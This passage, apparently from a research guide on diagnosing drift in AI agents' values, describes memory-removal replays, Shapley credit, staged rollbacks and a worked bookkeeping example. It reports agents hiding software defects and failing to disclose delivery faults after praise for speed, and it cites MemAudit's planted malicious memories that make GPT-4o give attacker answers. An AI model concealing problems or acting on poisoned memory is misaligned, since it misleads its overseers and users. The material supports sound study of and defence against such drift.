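Even a different model can pick up habits from a transplanted history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of related tasks. On shopping tasks, a larger Qwen model usually mentioned budgets and verification more often than a smaller one, but after inheriting the smaller model's history it mentioned them about as rarely as the smaller model did. Removing the written reasoning from the history, or summarising it, reduced this imitation. Researchers should therefore test the effects of transplanting the full history and a plain summary of the same facts separately. If only the full history changes the recipient's behaviour, the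 recipient may be copying the earlier model's way of working.

Such edits can also remove useful information. When the smaller model received the larger one's history, it completed 28.6 per cent of the later tasks on average, but only 12.5 per cent when that history left out the written reasoning. Researchers should repeat the skill check after every transplant or removal.

### Removing notes singly and in groups

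Asking a model to read a transcript and name the cause is unreliable. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best models used this way identify the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Shah instead changes a step, runs the agent forward again and compares the outcomes.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, apply this idea to individual memories:

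1. Restore the agent's saved state just before a decision.
2. Continue one copy with its retrieved memories unchanged.
3. Continue another with one memory rewritten to remove the suspected influence but keep its harmless facts.
4. Compare their next actions and final results.
5. Repeat the pair three times and take the majority result.

Rewriting a note is better than deleting it here because a memory program might retrieve another note in place of a deleted one. Each memory needs its own replays, so the number of replays grows with the number of memories.

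Three repeats are too few when the agent's choice varies from run to run. Suppose a note has no effect and the agent hides a problem half the time. If runs vary independently, in a quarter of pairs the agent will hide the problem with the original note and disclose it with the rewritten one. That happens in at least two of three pairs about 16 per cent of the time, so researchers who tested 40 such notes would wrongly blame about six. Pan and colleagues reduce this risk by giving both copies the same random seed. When studying values, researchers should also run many more replays and compare how often the agent hides the problem with each version of the note. With 100 replays of each version, they could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points.

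Removing one note at a time fails when several notes have the same effect. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious notes in agents' memories and tried to find them after the agents misbehaved. They scored each retrieved note by how much removing it reduced the harm when they replayed the event. When planted notes made up 20 per cent of memory, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 70 per cent of the targeted questions. Removing the highest-scoring notes cut this to 32 per cent, and adding a search for notes that contradicted the rest cut it to zero. With random deletion the rate was 74 per cent, so shrinking the memory alone didn't solve the problem.

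When planted notes made up 25 per cent of memory, GPT-4o still gave the attacker's answer 60 per cent of the time with the combined method in place. Tan and colleagues attribute this to notes that supported one another, and suggest rollback for such cases. Months of similar feedback could easily leave an agent with many mutually supporting notes.

The model's own knowledge can also replace a missing note. *Cited but Unused* (2026) removed passages to test whether a model's claims had come from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Removing all the passages scored slightly higher, at 0.62 to 0.75.

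Researchers can deal with overlap by adding notes as well as removing them. Suppose either of two notes is enough to lower disclosure by 18 points. Removing one from the full memory changes nothing, but adding one to an empty memory produces the whole fall. The Shapley value averages a note's effect over every order in which the notes could arrive:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 18) = 9$$

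Each note therefore gets half the credit. In Shah's test on an artificial system with two interacting causes, this method correctly gave the two causes nearly equal shares and a third step almost none. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of notes, so for a large memory, researchers have to sample the orders or treat related notes as one group.

It is also useful to replace a note with a transcript of the sessions that produced it. In the software-test experiments by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 5 hid most defects when it had its own notes but less than 1 per cent when it had raw transcripts, so the notes evidently caused the problem. Sonnet 4.6 still hid 45 per cent with transcripts, well above its rate without memory, so better notes would not have fully prevented the problem in that model.

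Experience stored in weights is harder to remove. Researchers can return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat the training without the group of examples they suspect caused the change. They also do a control run that leaves out the same number of examples, chosen at random.

### Restoring one part at a time

In a staged rollback, researchers separately restore the agent's instructions, memory and weights to their released versions. Each part can be either the released or the current version, so there are only eight combinations. Testing all eight with 400 dilemmas each would cost $32 at the earlier illustrative prices, and the results would not depend on the order in which the parts were restored.

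In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam replaced an agent's careful self-description with a decisive one for a period, then restored the careful one but left the agent's memory as it was. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and answered five workplace problems, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1 gave the answers two scores from 1 to 7, the first for how strongly they showed the decisive style and the second for how well they matched the current self-description.

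| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Built up after the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept from the edited period | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the share of a change that remains after a partial rollback:

$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

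A ratio of 0 means the old behaviour fully returned, and 1 means the rollback had no effect. Here, about two-thirds of the change remained.

The agent's memory may explain this. While it built up, users repeatedly told the agent that they valued speed and wanted few caveats, and the reverted agent may just have been following those requests. Users would presumably have made the same requests if nobody had edited the self-description, so the experiment needed a condition with the careful description throughout and the same user messages. Without it, the result does not show that the edit had any lasting effect of its own.

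The experiment also used only one model family and five tasks. The judge came from the same family as the agent and had access to the current self-description, which may have influenced its ratings. The edit alone produced the highest possible score, so the experiment could not detect any further effect of memory.

Tallam's later pilot used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks and a memory of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. It measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control answer, instead of using a judge. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But GPT-4o-mini's answers were about as far from the control with the careful description and irrelevant memory (0.149) as with the decisive description and no memory (0.153). Extra text in the context could explain this, and a distance doesn't show whether the answers had become more decisive. Tallam acknowledges that the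 pilot cannot separate a lasting effect from a general reaction to a changed context.

The ratio can also be imprecise, even with good data. Suppose an agent's disclosure score was 80 at release, fell to 64, and rose to 68 after researchers restored its instructions. Then $H = (68-80)/(64-80) = 0.75$. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 95 per cent interval for $H$ is roughly 0.44 to 1.06. Researchers should report the three scores as well as the ratio, and avoid the ratio when the original change was small.

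A successful rollback shows where the agent stored a change, but not whether the change was to a value or a belief, since notes can hold either.

### Letting the restored agent work on

Researchers can next put the restored agent back to work to see whether the change returns. They need to compare restored agents under the original pressure, restored agents doing neutral work, and copies of the released agent under the original pressure. If the restored agents change again only under pressure, that pressure is probably the cause. If they change faster than the released agents, something that encourages the change has survived the rollback. Huang and colleagues saw this in models that relearned a behaviour faster than they had first learned it.

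If an agent's weights are fixed, restoring its original instructions and memory restores the released agent, but its surroundings may still be different. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two agents with different regular partners. Within a day, one partner had stopped writing to her old contact's account and had begun writing to the account that now held his memory. The posts each agent saw still depended on whom its account followed, which the exchange had not changed. A rollback study therefore also needs to reset files, accounts and simulated users, or at least record how they have changed.

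### Sorting the result

The following table shows what each explanation predicts when researchers test the changed agent again.

| Explanation | Correct the suspected belief | Restore the missing instruction | Ask for the skill alone | Put the same facts in a neutral voice | Give unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | Change remains | Agent may obey, but the change remains where the instruction doesn't apply | Agent succeeds | Change remains | Change appears |
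| Changed belief | Old choices return | Little effect unless it settles the case | Agent succeeds | Change remains | Change appears where the belief matters |
| Lost instruction | Little effect | Old choices return | Agent succeeds | Little effect | Change appears where the instruction applied |
| Lost skill | Little effect | Little effect | Agent fails | Little effect | Change appears where the skill is needed |
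| Role adoption | Little effect | Agent may obey | Agent usually succeeds | Old choices return | Change depends on whether the role is in the context |

New facts could alter any agent's choices, so researchers should give the same correction to the released agent and compare the two agents' choices. A lost skill may also have been stored in the notes, since *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that memory updates can push out useful entries. If so, restoring those entries should restore the skill.

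Suppose a bookkeeping agent with fixed weights has been praised for speed throughout four months of work. It has added a line about punctuality to its instructions, and 12 of its 300 notes concern delays. Researchers retest it with 400 new dilemmas about accounts and run 100 copies on a delivery plan with a fault that will delay dispatch.

| Version tested | Chose disclosure | Mentioned the delivery fault |
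|---|---|---|
| Released agent | 80% | 85 of 100 |
| Changed agent | 64% | 48 of 100 |
| Original instructions restored | 68% | 52 of 100 |
| Original memory restored | 76% | 78 of 100 |
| The 12 notes replaced with neutral ones | 75% | 74 of 100 |
| 12 other notes replaced | 64% | 50 of 100 |
| The 12 notes reworded in a neutral voice | 67% | 53 of 100 |
| Changed agent, told that lateness costs nothing | 79% | 54 of 100 |
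| Released agent, told the same | 82% | 87 of 100 |

The agent still finds every discrepancy and delivery fault when there is no deadline, so it has not lost the skill. Restoring its instructions and rewording its notes have little effect, so a lost instruction or an adopted role is unlikely to be the cause. Most of the change depends on the 12 notes as a group, although replacing any one of them moves the disclosure score by less than 3 points.

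In the accounts, correcting the agent about lateness nearly closes the gap with the released agent, so a mistaken belief about the consequences of delay explains most of that change. In the delivery plan, a gap of 33 copies remains after the correction. Changed values are the leading explanation for this gap, but another belief could also explain it, such as that employers dislike hearing about faults. Researchers should test for that belief too before they call the change value drift.

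They then restore the agent's instructions, replace the 12 notes, and run 20 copies for 40 more sessions while praising them for speed. Disclosure falls from 79 to 62 per cent. It falls only from 80 to 74 per cent in 20 copies of the released agent doing the same work, and stays near 79 per cent in 20 restored copies praised for layout. The praise is therefore bringing the change back, and something in the other 288 notes is probably speeding it up. Restoring the whole memory would remove whatever in those notes speeds up the change, but the agent would probably change again unless its users also stopped rewarding speed alone.
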